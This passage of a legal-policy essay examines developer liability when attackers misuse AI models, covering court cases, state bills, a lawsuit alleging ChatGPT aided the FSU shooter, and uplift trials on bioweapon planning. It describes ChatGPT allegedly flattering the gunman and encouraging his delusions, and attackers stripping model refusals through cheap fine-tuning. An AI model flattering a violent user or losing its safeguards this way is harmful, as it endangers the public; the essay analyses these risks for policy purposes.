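The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed the decision in November 1997. The appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that specifically intends to help people commit murder. It also held that Maryland law allows victims to sue for aiding and abetting and that the families had enough evidence to go to trial. SPLC's *Murder By the Book* reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal. Paladin later settled, so no jury decided the case.

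The judges compared Perry's actions with the book's instructions and concluded that a jury could find "substantial assistance" from the match. They did not consider whether he could have learned the same techniques elsewhere, or whether he would have killed the three victims without the book. This is the most useful part of the decision for critics of the uplift test, because it means a publisher could face liability for supplying instructions without anyone comparing them with other available sources.

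The Paladin ruling is much less useful against a developer that never wanted to help criminals. The judges relied heavily on Paladin's concessions, and the other evidence of intent they listed was also unusual. The book described itself as a guide to murder and urged readers on, the catalogue that sold it advertised it in those terms, and it arguably had no genuine lawful use. None of this is true of a general-purpose model that writes emails and code and that its developer has trained to refuse violent requests.

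The judges also wrote that the First Amendment may in some contexts prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse. They distinguished Paladin from film-makers and broadcasters whose audiences copy a crime, because those audiences misuse what they saw, while Perry used *Hit Man* as its publisher intended. A developer would argue that it is more like the film-makers. The First Amendment could support that argument only if the court treated a model's answers as speech, but the developer could deny intent either way.

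The victims might still argue for a lower standard. In *Rice*, the Fourth Circuit noted that a civil claim for aiding and abetting can require less than a criminal prosecution, perhaps only that the crime was the natural consequence of the defendant's conduct. The families had also sued for negligence and strict liability, but the court left those claims for the trial judge, so it did not decide whether a merely careless publisher must pay.

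The closest match to Paladin in an AI case would be a fine-tuner who trained an open-weight model on attack manuals and advertised it to criminals. He could hardly defend himself by saying that his customers might have read the manuals instead. The comparison would not extend to the model's original developer unless it shared his purpose.

Defenders of the uplift test can accept all of this, because someone who deliberately joins in a crime has done wrong whether or not the criminal needed him, whereas a careless developer's fault lies in the danger it added. But *Rice* weakens their comparison between models and manuals, because it shows that a manual is not always an innocent alternative. If the attacker had used both a model and a book like *Hit Man*, the victims could argue that both causes were wrongful, and the dispute over lightning and campers would not arise.

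### Strict liability

Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm they caused whether or not they had been careless.

Weil (2024) argues for this rule in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, a commentary on the website of the research organisation LawAI. He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a company could follow every recognised precaution and still release something disastrous. Under the version of SB 1047 he discussed, a developer that reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model lacked dangerous capabilities would not have broken the law.

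Weil wants companies to look for precautions that no legislature or judge has thought of yet. Negligence law gives them little reason to, since a court can hardly call a company careless for not using a method nobody had invented. A company that has to pay regardless gains from finding the method. The developer whose old weights became dangerous because of someone else's later invention would probably win a negligence case but lose under Weil's rule.

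He expects the objection that this would discourage innovation. He answers that a model worth building should produce more value than harm, so its developer can pay for the harm and still make a profit. If the developer can't, he argues, society is better off without the model. Defenders of a narrower rule could reply that developers collect only part of the value their models create. A free open-weight model may help millions of people and earn its developer very little, yet the developer would owe the full cost of an attack.

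Weil finds a legal basis in the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting. Courts apply strict liability to an uncommon activity if it poses a foreseeable and serious risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so he has a good argument that the activity is uncommon.

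The words "all actors" are a bigger obstacle in misuse cases. Dynamite can injure the neighbours even if everyone involved is careful, but a model that is dangerous only in a criminal's hands would be harmless if everyone, including the criminal, took reasonable care. Weil's argument is stronger for accidents in which the model itself behaves unpredictably, which he emphasises when he writes of "uncontrollable behavior". A legislature could write a wider rule that also covers misuse.

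Even then, the victims would have to prove causation. Weil proposes that developers pay "for the harm they cause", so a company could still try to show that the attacker would have done the same damage with a manual.

Strict liability, however, would change what the court compares. The café's customer had to compare the unmarked wet floor with a marked one, but if the café were strictly liable for mopping, she could compare it with a dry floor. Victims of a misused model could likewise treat building and releasing it as the relevant act. The company could then no longer argue that better safeguards would also have failed, but it could still argue that the attacker could have managed without any model.

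Weil has an economic reason to keep that defence. He wants developers to bear the costs they impose on others, and they don't impose a cost that would have arisen without them. In the earlier example, a release added $500,000 a year in expected damage. Under negligence law, a careful company would pay none of that, and the public would bear it. Under strict liability, the company would pay the full $500,000 if courts applied a test of causation, and $5.5 million if they didn't. Weil's case for strict liability is therefore an argument against requiring proof of carelessness, and it is compatible with measuring uplift.

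A company may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose its model creates a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm, and the company and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the expected payment is only $100 million. Weil would make developers of potentially hazardous systems carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities grew. He would also let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger. If such an accident had a 10% chance of happening, punitive damages of $9 billion would close the $900 million gap in expected payments. To calculate that award, a court would still have to estimate how much of the danger came from the model, so it would still have to compare the model with manuals.

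### New York's clause on intervening human actors

New York briefly adopted wording that dealt directly with a human attacker. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a model. The harm had to come through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

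The definition ended with a clause about harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted. Such harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if all three of these conditions held:

- the activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities;
- different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

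DLA Piper's guide *The RAISE Act* (2025) points out that the 2025 act, unlike California's laws, contained no separate exclusion for public information. A company could not have escaped liability simply by showing that an ordinary person could look up what its model had told the attacker. The manual would have mattered only as evidence that the model was not a substantial factor or had not materially enabled the harm. The act did not define "substantial factor", and if a court had read the term as California courts usually do, it would have applied the but-for test.

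The word "probable" in the foreseeability condition could have protected developers more than it first appears. Suppose a million people download a model and one of them uses it to build a weapon. The company would argue that misuse by any particular person was very unlikely, while the state would argue that, with a million downloads, misuse by somebody was likely. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, argues that foreseeability in this general sense helps establish a duty of care but leaves open how to divide fault among several parties.

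The $1,000 fine-tune is also relevant to the preventability condition. If an attacker could strip out any safeguard at that price, a developer of open weights would have argued that no reasonable measure could have stopped the attacker. The state's best answer would have been that keeping the weights private was itself a security measure.

The clause was part of a definition that determined what developers had to guard against, and the act gave private individuals no right to sue, so victims could not have used the clause to win damages in any case. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

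According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the governor signed an amending law, S8828, on 27 March 2026. It repealed and replaced the whole article. Under its own terms, the original act was due to take effect about a week earlier, so the clause was in force for a few days at most. The replacement text from the New York State Senate does not mention intervening human actors, substantial factors or probable consequences. It instead uses the definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, including the exclusion for public information.

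New York's move from a rule about foreseeable attackers to one about public information is weak evidence that legislators changed their minds about causation, though defenders of the uplift test can cite it. DLA Piper reported in December 2025 that Hochul had agreed on amendments with the legislature to bring the act closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a general alignment that also covers which companies count as large developers and how much they can be fined.

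The amended act, which the state will enforce from January 2027, still gives victims no right to sue. It also keeps a provision from the 2025 version that lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, who in misuse cases will usually be the attacker.

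## The case against making developers pay for someone else's crime

Under the uplift test, a developer escapes liability if its model gave the attacker little extra help. Some critics of developer liability would excuse the developer even if the model helped a great deal, because another person chose to commit the crime. If they are right, a court doesn't need to compare the model with manuals.

### The criminal's choice

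Even if an attacker would have failed without a model, his decision to hurt people still explains why anyone got hurt. He stuck to that decision for months and acted on it, while almost everyone else who had the same model did nothing of the kind.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made the classic version of this argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that when someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation another person created, his act usually breaks the causal link between the first person's conduct and the harm. If a gardener leaves a can of petrol by a fence and a passer-by uses it to burn down the house, most people would say the passer-by caused the fire, even though there would have been no fire without the can. In American courts, this argument usually comes up under proximate cause.

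Brown (2026) makes a popular version of the same point in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. She writes that people used to blame individual crimes on violent films and television, then on video games, then on social media, and now blame AI.

However, courts make a large exception when the risk of a crime is the reason a precaution was needed. In that case, the crime does not excuse failing to take the precaution. A landlord who ignores a broken lock on the front door may have to compensate a tenant attacked by a burglar, even though the burglar acted freely, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. Victims of an AI-assisted attack can make the same argument about a model's refusals, which exist because some users are dangerous.

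A developer can answer that a landlord knows his tenants and has one door to fix, while a developer has millions of users and has never heard of the victims. That answer is fairly good if the developer had no particular reason to expect a serious crime, but poor if its own tests had shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

### A biology teacher on YouTube

One critic of SB 1047 imagined a brilliant biology teacher whose YouTube lessons reach students all over the world, some of whom start companies. One viewer uses the lessons to make a weapon and kills several people, but the teacher owes nothing because free speech protects him. The critic then imagined an AI model that explains biology equally well and brings the same benefits, but also has one user who kills people. He feared that a law like SB 1047 would make the developer pay. He thought this made no more sense than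 tolerating deaths from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to absurd standards.

This is a harder case than the library book, because the teacher may have given the killer a lot of uplift. The facts were already public, but the killer couldn't use them until somebody explained them well. Good teaching is supposed to help students do things they couldn't have done without it. A rule that holds people liable for uplift would therefore fall mainly on those who explain things best.

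A defender of the bill replied that a model is more like a private tutor than a video, because it answers one person's questions, finds his mistakes and suggests what to try next. If a biologist had privately coached a stranger who went on to make a new bioweapon, the police would want to know whether the biologist was an accomplice, and his messages might settle the matter. The defender also pointed out that laypeople do not currently carry out mass-casualty attacks after watching videos. If they started doing so after using models, the models would be adding something that videos had not.

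The reply is right that tutoring can help an attacker more than a lecture. But the biologist would be an accomplice because he understood what his pupil was doing, and usually nobody at an AI company has read the conversation. With a closed model, a court can at least consider whether the company should have noticed, since the conversation passed through its computers. With an open-weight model, the tutoring is just as personal, but the company never sees it.

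The teacher's legal protection comes from the First Amendment. It did not protect the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin*, which had conceded that it intended to help murderers, but an ordinary teacher has no such intention. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers get the same protection. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that one of its chatbots led him to do it. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared her suit to earlier ones over music, films, television and video games, which courts had thrown out.

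A federal judge in Florida rejected the free-speech defence in May 2025, "at least for now", Payne (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The judge also held that the claimant, Garcia, had adequately alleged a duty of care, according to Rinkerman (2026) in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Garcia still had to prove them.

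Her case helps other claimants on free speech and duty, but it does much less to answer the argument about a criminal's choice. The person who died was the user himself, and no criminal came between him and the company. (Courts have often treated suicide as a free choice too, so the case is not irrelevant.)

### Developers that cannot watch their users

Another objection is that liability for misuse would burden open developers most, because they have the least control over how others use their models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in a Stanford policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023).

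A company with a closed model can cut off suspicious users and fix a dangerous flaw for everyone the same day. It also earns money from its users, which helps pay for insurance. A developer that publishes its weights can do none of this once people have downloaded them. Its exposure lasts as long as the copies do and grows with each new fine-tune, including those it has never heard of and earns nothing from.

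In an invented example, a free model is worth $50 million to its users and $1 million to its developer, and people will misuse it to do $3 million of damage. Releasing it leaves society $48 million better off. If the developer must pay for all the damage, it loses $2 million by releasing the model, so it keeps the weights private. A company that could sell access to the same model for $10 million would do so, although the damage would be the same.

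The $2 million loss in the example arises only under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, and a court deciding what was reasonable can take the $50 million of benefits into account. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may still find carelessness where there was none. Even a developer that expects to win must pay its lawyers, which a university laboratory may not be able to afford.

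People who want more liability can also reply that the developer chose to give up control, knowing that it could never take the weights back. If its tests suggest that the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, being unable to monitor users is a reason to take more care before publishing. The argument from unequal burdens therefore works best for models that do a lot of good and can do only limited harm.

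### The Florida State University lawsuit

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The authorities charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. A survivor also sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

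Ikner used the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) describes as a uniform product that OpenAI does not customise for individual users. Because no fine-tuned model was involved, the case cannot show how a court would divide responsibility between an original developer and a fine-tuner. It still raises the question of whether a developer must pay for a stranger's crime.

Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months and that it:

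- identified guns and ammunition from his photographs and explained how to use the guns;
- told him when the student union was busiest;
- described which kinds of mass shooting attract national news coverage;
- flattered him and encouraged his delusions;
- never referred him to a human reviewer, although he had discussed suicide, extremism and school shootings.

OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had given factual answers that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged illegal activity. Brown agrees that the attacker could have found the same information with a basic search. She adds that a motivated criminal won't give up just because a chatbot refuses to answer.

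This defence fits the first three allegations well. A student would already know that the student union is busy at lunchtime. By Joshi's own account, the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman went back to his car for a handgun, so advice on operating the shotgun seems unlikely to have caused any deaths.

The timing of the shooting is a better argument for Chabba's widow, because she has to show only that her husband would have lived, not that there would have been no shooting. Chabba was a food-service executive visiting the campus. If ChatGPT's answer led the gunman to come at noon instead of four o'clock, Chabba might have been somewhere else by four, even if other people would have died. She would have to prove that the gunman relied on the answer and would not otherwise have picked the same hour.

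Comparing ChatGPT to a gun manual doesn't answer the allegation of encouragement, since a manual doesn't flatter its reader or sympathise with his loneliness. OpenAI therefore has to dispute what happened. It can point out that, even on Joshi's account, ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice gave him the number of a suicide hotline. Joshi would also have to show that the flattery helped turn Ikner's thoughts into a decision to kill, which is much harder than proving that he looked up a fact.

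Public sources also have little bearing on the last allegation. Joshi says that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, so ChatGPT should be compared with a version that had flagged the attacker, much as the café's wet floor had to be compared with a wet floor and a sign. The court would have to decide whether a reviewer would have called the police and whether the police would have acted in time.

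### Defences that do not depend on uplift

OpenAI moved to dismiss Joshi's suit in September 2026. According to Law360, the company argued that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. Both arguments are different from the claim that the information was public.

| Defence | What it asserts | Does it depend on uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | The gunman could have got the same help elsewhere | Yes |
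| No duty | The law did not require OpenAI to protect strangers from this user | No |
| No foreseeability | OpenAI could not reasonably have expected the shooting | No |
| Free speech | The Constitution protects ChatGPT's answers | No |

OpenAI's first defence is that ChatGPT's answers made no difference. It could still argue this after losing on the other three defences, as long as everything ChatGPT told the gunman was in the university library. If ChatGPT had told him something he could not have learned anywhere else, OpenAI would lose the first defence but could still win on any of the others.

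American law does not generally require people to control strangers or warn others about them. It makes exceptions for certain relationships, such as that between a psychotherapist and a patient who threatens somebody. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada are mainly about OpenAI's failure to warn the police, and OpenAI denies in its December motion to dismiss them that it has a psychotherapist's duty.

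Joshi makes two arguments against applying this rule. She says OpenAI acted by selling an unsafe product, rather than merely failing to act. She also says it took on a special duty by promising to develop AI for the benefit of "all of humanity". The second argument seems weak, because a mission statement is a vague promise and courts would hesitate to let everyone on earth sue over it.

OpenAI has so many users that it could foresee one of them eventually committing a murder. The dispute is over whether it should have recognised the danger in Ikner's conversations. Brown notes that each of his questions had innocent explanations. People ask about guns because they hunt and about school shootings because they are afraid of them. She also doubts that ChatGPT could connect conversations held at different times. The *Complaint* answers that, days before the shooting, ChatGPT remembered that Ikner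 had recently become a Christian.

The information's public availability suggests that the gunman could have managed without ChatGPT, and also that his questions were too ordinary to alarm anyone. The second point helps the developer with individual questions but not with the whole pattern, which is what Joshi relies on.

Brown's practical objection is that companies afraid of lawsuits would report far too many people. In a hypothetical example, ten out of 100 million users are planning a shooting, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. The police would receive about 10,000 reports, of which nine would be real. Officers would waste much of their time, and some of their visits to innocent people could go badly.

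This is a good argument against making companies send every warning straight to the police, but a weaker one against having employees read the flagged conversations first, which Joshi also proposes. A company valued at $852 billion could afford to have employees read 10,000 conversations. They would make mistakes too, but they could remove the most obvious false alarms.

An open-weight developer couldn't use many of Joshi's other proposals. Filtering users' requests, keeping a memory of warning signs and passing risky conversations to a moderator all depend on the company running the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes weights could still follow her suggestions to test the model more thoroughly, let outsiders audit it and delay its release. It could also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a fine-tuner could undo that training. If Joshi wins because OpenAI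 failed to monitor a user, the ruling will therefore be of limited help to the victims of the $1,000 fine-tune.

Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Separately, Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting and filed a state lawsuit against it in June.

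### A shield for developers in Illinois

A legislature could settle the matter by protecting developers directly. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill to do this, SB 3444, in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. It says that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met these conditions:

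- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model.

Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting on its own. This is almost the same definition as in New York's original RAISE Act.

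The Illinois bill does not limit how much the model may have helped. It would shield a developer even if the model turned an attacker with no chance of success into one who was certain to succeed. The definition covers only harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", almost the same words that California's SB 1047 used to identify the harms developers had to prevent. A developer whose model did not materially enable an attack would fall outside the shield, but would rarely need it, because the ordinary defence that the model made no difference would be available.

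A careless company would keep the shield too. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a company that should have discovered a risk but didn't would still be protected. The protocol has to cover certain subjects, such as testing and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests. A company could promise one week of testing where a careful company would have done three months, keep its promise, and owe the victims nothing.

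Open-weight developers would benefit considerably. The bill requires a plan for monitoring misuse only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer", so a company that only published its weights would have little to put in its plan. The bill also doesn't mention fine-tunes. The attacker who spent $1,000 on his fine-tune would still be liable because he acted intentionally, but the original developer could probably keep the shield if it had not been reckless in publishing the weights.

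OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, and its rival Anthropic opposed it. One argument for the bill's liability shield is that it tells companies in advance what they must do, instead of leaving them to guess what a jury will think after a disaster. Congress made a similar choice in 2005, when it protected gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. That law has an exception for sellers who supply a gun to someone they should know is likely to misuse it, but the Illinois bill has no equivalent exception for developers.

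The threshold also produces a strange result. If a careless company's model helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon and injured nobody else, the families could sue for negligence, but if one more person died, the company would have the shield. The shield would not affect Joshi's lawsuit even if Illinois law applied, because the shooting fell far below the threshold and did not involve a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting alone.

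The bill has made little progress. The Illinois Senate repeatedly extended the committee deadline, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, with no vote recorded (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

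## What the model's help should be compared with

A developer without a liability shield like the one proposed in Illinois may have to argue that its model made no difference to an attack. How much the model helped depends on what the attacker could have done without it, so the company will argue that the attacker had good alternatives, and the victims will dispute that.

In a negligence case, the evidence may show what the attacker would have used without the model. An attacker who had manuals but no money, for example, would not have hired a consultant, so the model's help should be compared with the manuals. Companies and regulators that assess a model before its release have no attacker to investigate, so they have to choose a baseline, and they have chosen very different ones.

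### Five possible baselines

A written manual is the easiest baseline for a jury to picture, and a company relies on this baseline when it says its model only repeated public information. But it is the baseline that helps the company least, because a manual can't answer questions, and a reader who misunderstands it may never find out. If the attacker would have had only the manual, his chance of success would probably have been low, and the model probably raised it a lot, unless the model did little more than repeat the manual.

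Researchers more often compare a model with open web search. Kapoor and colleagues give web search as an example of the older technology a model should be judged against, and many trials let the control group use the internet. This comparison favours the company more than one with the manual alone, because a search engine can find the manual, a simpler guide and a forum where people answer questions. Web search is also becoming hard to separate from AI, since search engines now often display a model's answer above the links.

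The comparison with a hired expert comes up mainly in arguments about SB 1047. One of the bill's defenders wrote that a model which merely translates the jargon of bioweapons research probably contributes nothing material if the attacker could easily hire an unscrupulous expert at an affordable price. That may be realistic for some cybercrime, because criminals sell their services to each other. It rarely would be for a bioweapon, because the attacker would need money and contacts and would have to confide in a stranger who might go to the police. So this comparison helps a company only when the attacker is rich or well connected. California's SB 53 includes models that give "expert-level assistance" with a weapon in its definition of catastrophic risk, but that phrase sets how good the help must be, regardless of whom the attacker could have hired.

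A closed model is the natural comparison when victims say that a company should never have published a model's weights, because the company could have sold access through its servers instead. Kapoor and colleagues suggest this baseline for judging open releases. They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users get round their safeguards too, sometimes by fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's service.

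Whether the closed baseline favours the victims or the open developer therefore depends on the closed model's safeguards. Suppose an attacker would have a 20% chance of success with a closed model's help and a 5% chance with manuals alone. If he has a one-in-four chance of getting past the safeguards and would otherwise use the manuals, his overall chance of success is ¼ × 20% + ¾ × 5%, or 8.75%. If he has a three-in-four chance of getting past them, it is 16.25%. Strong safeguards help the victims because they bring the baseline close to that of the manuals, while weak safeguards raise it and help the open developer.

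The most favourable baseline for a developer is usually another open-weight model of similar ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, uses this baseline. Reflection set out to ensure that releasing Beam would add no risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem", which includes every comparable model that people can already download.

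### What an ordinary person can find and use

A scientific paper can be public for decades without helping an untrained attacker. He has to learn that it exists, find a copy, understand it, notice what it leaves out and carry out what it describes. A model can help him with any of these steps without telling him any unpublished facts.

SB 1047's ordinary-person standard was meant to deal with this. Calvin explains that under it, access for people with "highly specialized skills" would no longer be enough.

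The new wording started an argument online, in which a critic objected that the bill did not exempt all public information, though supporters kept saying it did. A company could still be liable for public information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. The critic thought that tort law assumes an ordinary person knows little beyond facts like ice making roads slippery, so even basic facts about computers might fall outside the exemption.

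A defender of the bill replied that its test was what an ordinary person could access, which is much more than what that person knows. The defender believed that chatbots too small for the bill to cover had already made nearly all existing information accessible to everyone, so a large model would lose the exemption only if it did new intellectual work essential to the harm.

The defender was right about the text, but "accessible" can be read in more than one way. Calvin's virology example is the easy case. Anyone might be able to download each of the obscure papers, but nobody had published the synthesis, so an ordinary person had no access to it. The harder case is a model that restates in plain English a whole procedure from one paper written in dense jargon. An ordinary person could open that paper and learn nothing from it. The defender who raised the hired expert thought that the exemption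 should not apply automatically here, and that a court should also consider whether the harm would have happened without the model. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the words "by an ordinary person" would add very little.

Another participant pointed out that somebody who wanted to protect AI companies could publish guides to chemistry, biology and computing that any ordinary person could understand. Each guide would widen the exemption but also help any attacker who read it.

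### "Substantially similar form"

The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces includes a test of "substantially similar form". Under this test, a regulator can compare the model's answer with the best public source and no longer has to estimate what an average reader could manage.

This is stricter than SB 1047 in some cases and looser in others. A plain-English explanation of a difficult paper is arguably not in a similar form to the paper, so it would count as part of the model's risk. Most tutoring would count too, since a reader can't look up on a website that his own cells died because his incubator was too warm, even if he could have worked it out from any textbook. But the exclusion applies if a model recites a page from an obscure specialist journal almost word for word, even though few people would have found the page.

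SB 53 also excludes rival models from the baseline, because foundation models of any size don't count as public sources. A developer could perhaps still cite a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, because it might not meet the definition of a foundation model, which requires broad training data and general output.

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same exclusion. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* shortens the end of it to "another source", omitting the words that prevent rival models from counting as that source.

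Both are transparency laws, and neither makes a company compensate victims. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* puts the fines at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A judge in a negligence case could use the definition as a sign of what legislators considered a fair comparison, but would not have to follow it.

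The laws could still affect a lawsuit indirectly. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though California makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that called its risk negligible only because its rivals' models were equally dangerous would be using a comparison that the definition leaves out. Companies' published risk assessments may also become evidence of what they knew.

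### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to stop researchers from talking past each other. One researcher could show that an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, while another could show that the same information was already on the internet. Both would be right, and they could draw opposite conclusions about risk. The framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 adapts threat modelling, a method that security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

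1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to sexual images faked without the subject's consent and concluded that the marginal risk from open models was considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used earlier technology to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Unlike these tools, open models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, after which even a non-expert could make the images. Defence looked difficult, since many of the models ran on an ordinary phone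 or laptop.

In February 2024, they reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a closed model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anyone repeating the assessment now would have to account for the far more capable tools available to both attackers and defenders.

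Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough by itself to show an added risk to society.

The framework is better suited to forecasting risk than to deciding liability at trial. A spam filter that stops most fraudulent emails lowers the marginal risk of a model that writes them, but a victim who sues has received an email that got through. Kapoor and colleagues also say the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't prescribe a baseline either. They let researchers compare a model with web search, closed models or even hypothetical alternatives, as long as they state their choice. A company therefore can't defend its baseline merely by saying it used a marginal-risk approach.

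### How rival models move the baseline

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with manuals, 15% with a rival open-weight model and 17% with the model he actually used. The model he used multiplied his chance by 3.4 compared with the manuals and by 1.13 compared with the rival model. In 100 attempts like his, it would produce 12 more successes than the manuals and two more than the rival model.

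If the rival came out a month after the model, the company would have found a ratio of 3.4 in pre-release tests, but a court considering an attack a year later might find a ratio of 1.13.

Reflection applied the rival-model comparison to Beam. Under its safety framework, a risk is "Limited" if the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially increase threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection gave Beam this rating for biological weapons after several tests, including a small trial with human participants.

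An outside provider recruited people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, and aliases hid which was which. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus using only the model, and did no laboratory work. An expert's marks against 14 weighted criteria made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far each plan got through the necessary stages.

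The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, mostly because one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so both medians were zero, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, that the study covered a single pathogen and that a written plan doesn't test laboratory skill or access to materials. It sees a slight safety advantage for Beam but concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift.

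The trial had no group working without a model, so it could not directly measure what either model adds to manuals or web search. It does set a rough upper limit for Beam, which cannot have raised its ten users' average score by more than 0.4 points, since nobody can score below zero. But ten people are too few to rule out occasional successes. Even if one novice in five could write a good plan with Beam, about 11% of groups of ten would contain nobody who did.

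The missing group matters most for the person who scored 56. That person might have pieced together much the same plan from the web, or the plan might have depended on Kimi K3. If that person had been a real attacker, the victims would have needed to know which was true, and the group's average could not have shown it.

Refusals may explain part of the gap between the models. Beam and Kimi K3 scored about the same on a separate test of practical knowledge about human pathogens (61% and 60%, against a median below 31% for human experts). But Beam refused 64.6% of the requests in a test of dangerous biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the Beam group did badly because Beam declined to help, an attacker who spent $1,000 training away the refusals might close the gap or reverse it. A comparison meant for a case like his would have to give both groups fine-tuned models.

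Under SB 53, Kimi K3 would not count as an alternative source of information because it is a foundation model, but the law probably doesn't apply to Beam. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was initially trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its initial training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (six times the product of those two numbers), which is a thirtieth of the law's threshold. To reach the threshold, Beam's later training would have had to use nearly 30 times as many operations as its initial training.

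### A baseline fixed in 2021

A company can stop the baseline from moving by tying it to a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Under this rule, the rival model in the invented example would not count, and the ratio would stay at 3.4 however many similar models other companies released.

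OpenAI keeps its measure of danger fixed, but it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

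This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when it judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The four sets of rules count different things as available without the model:

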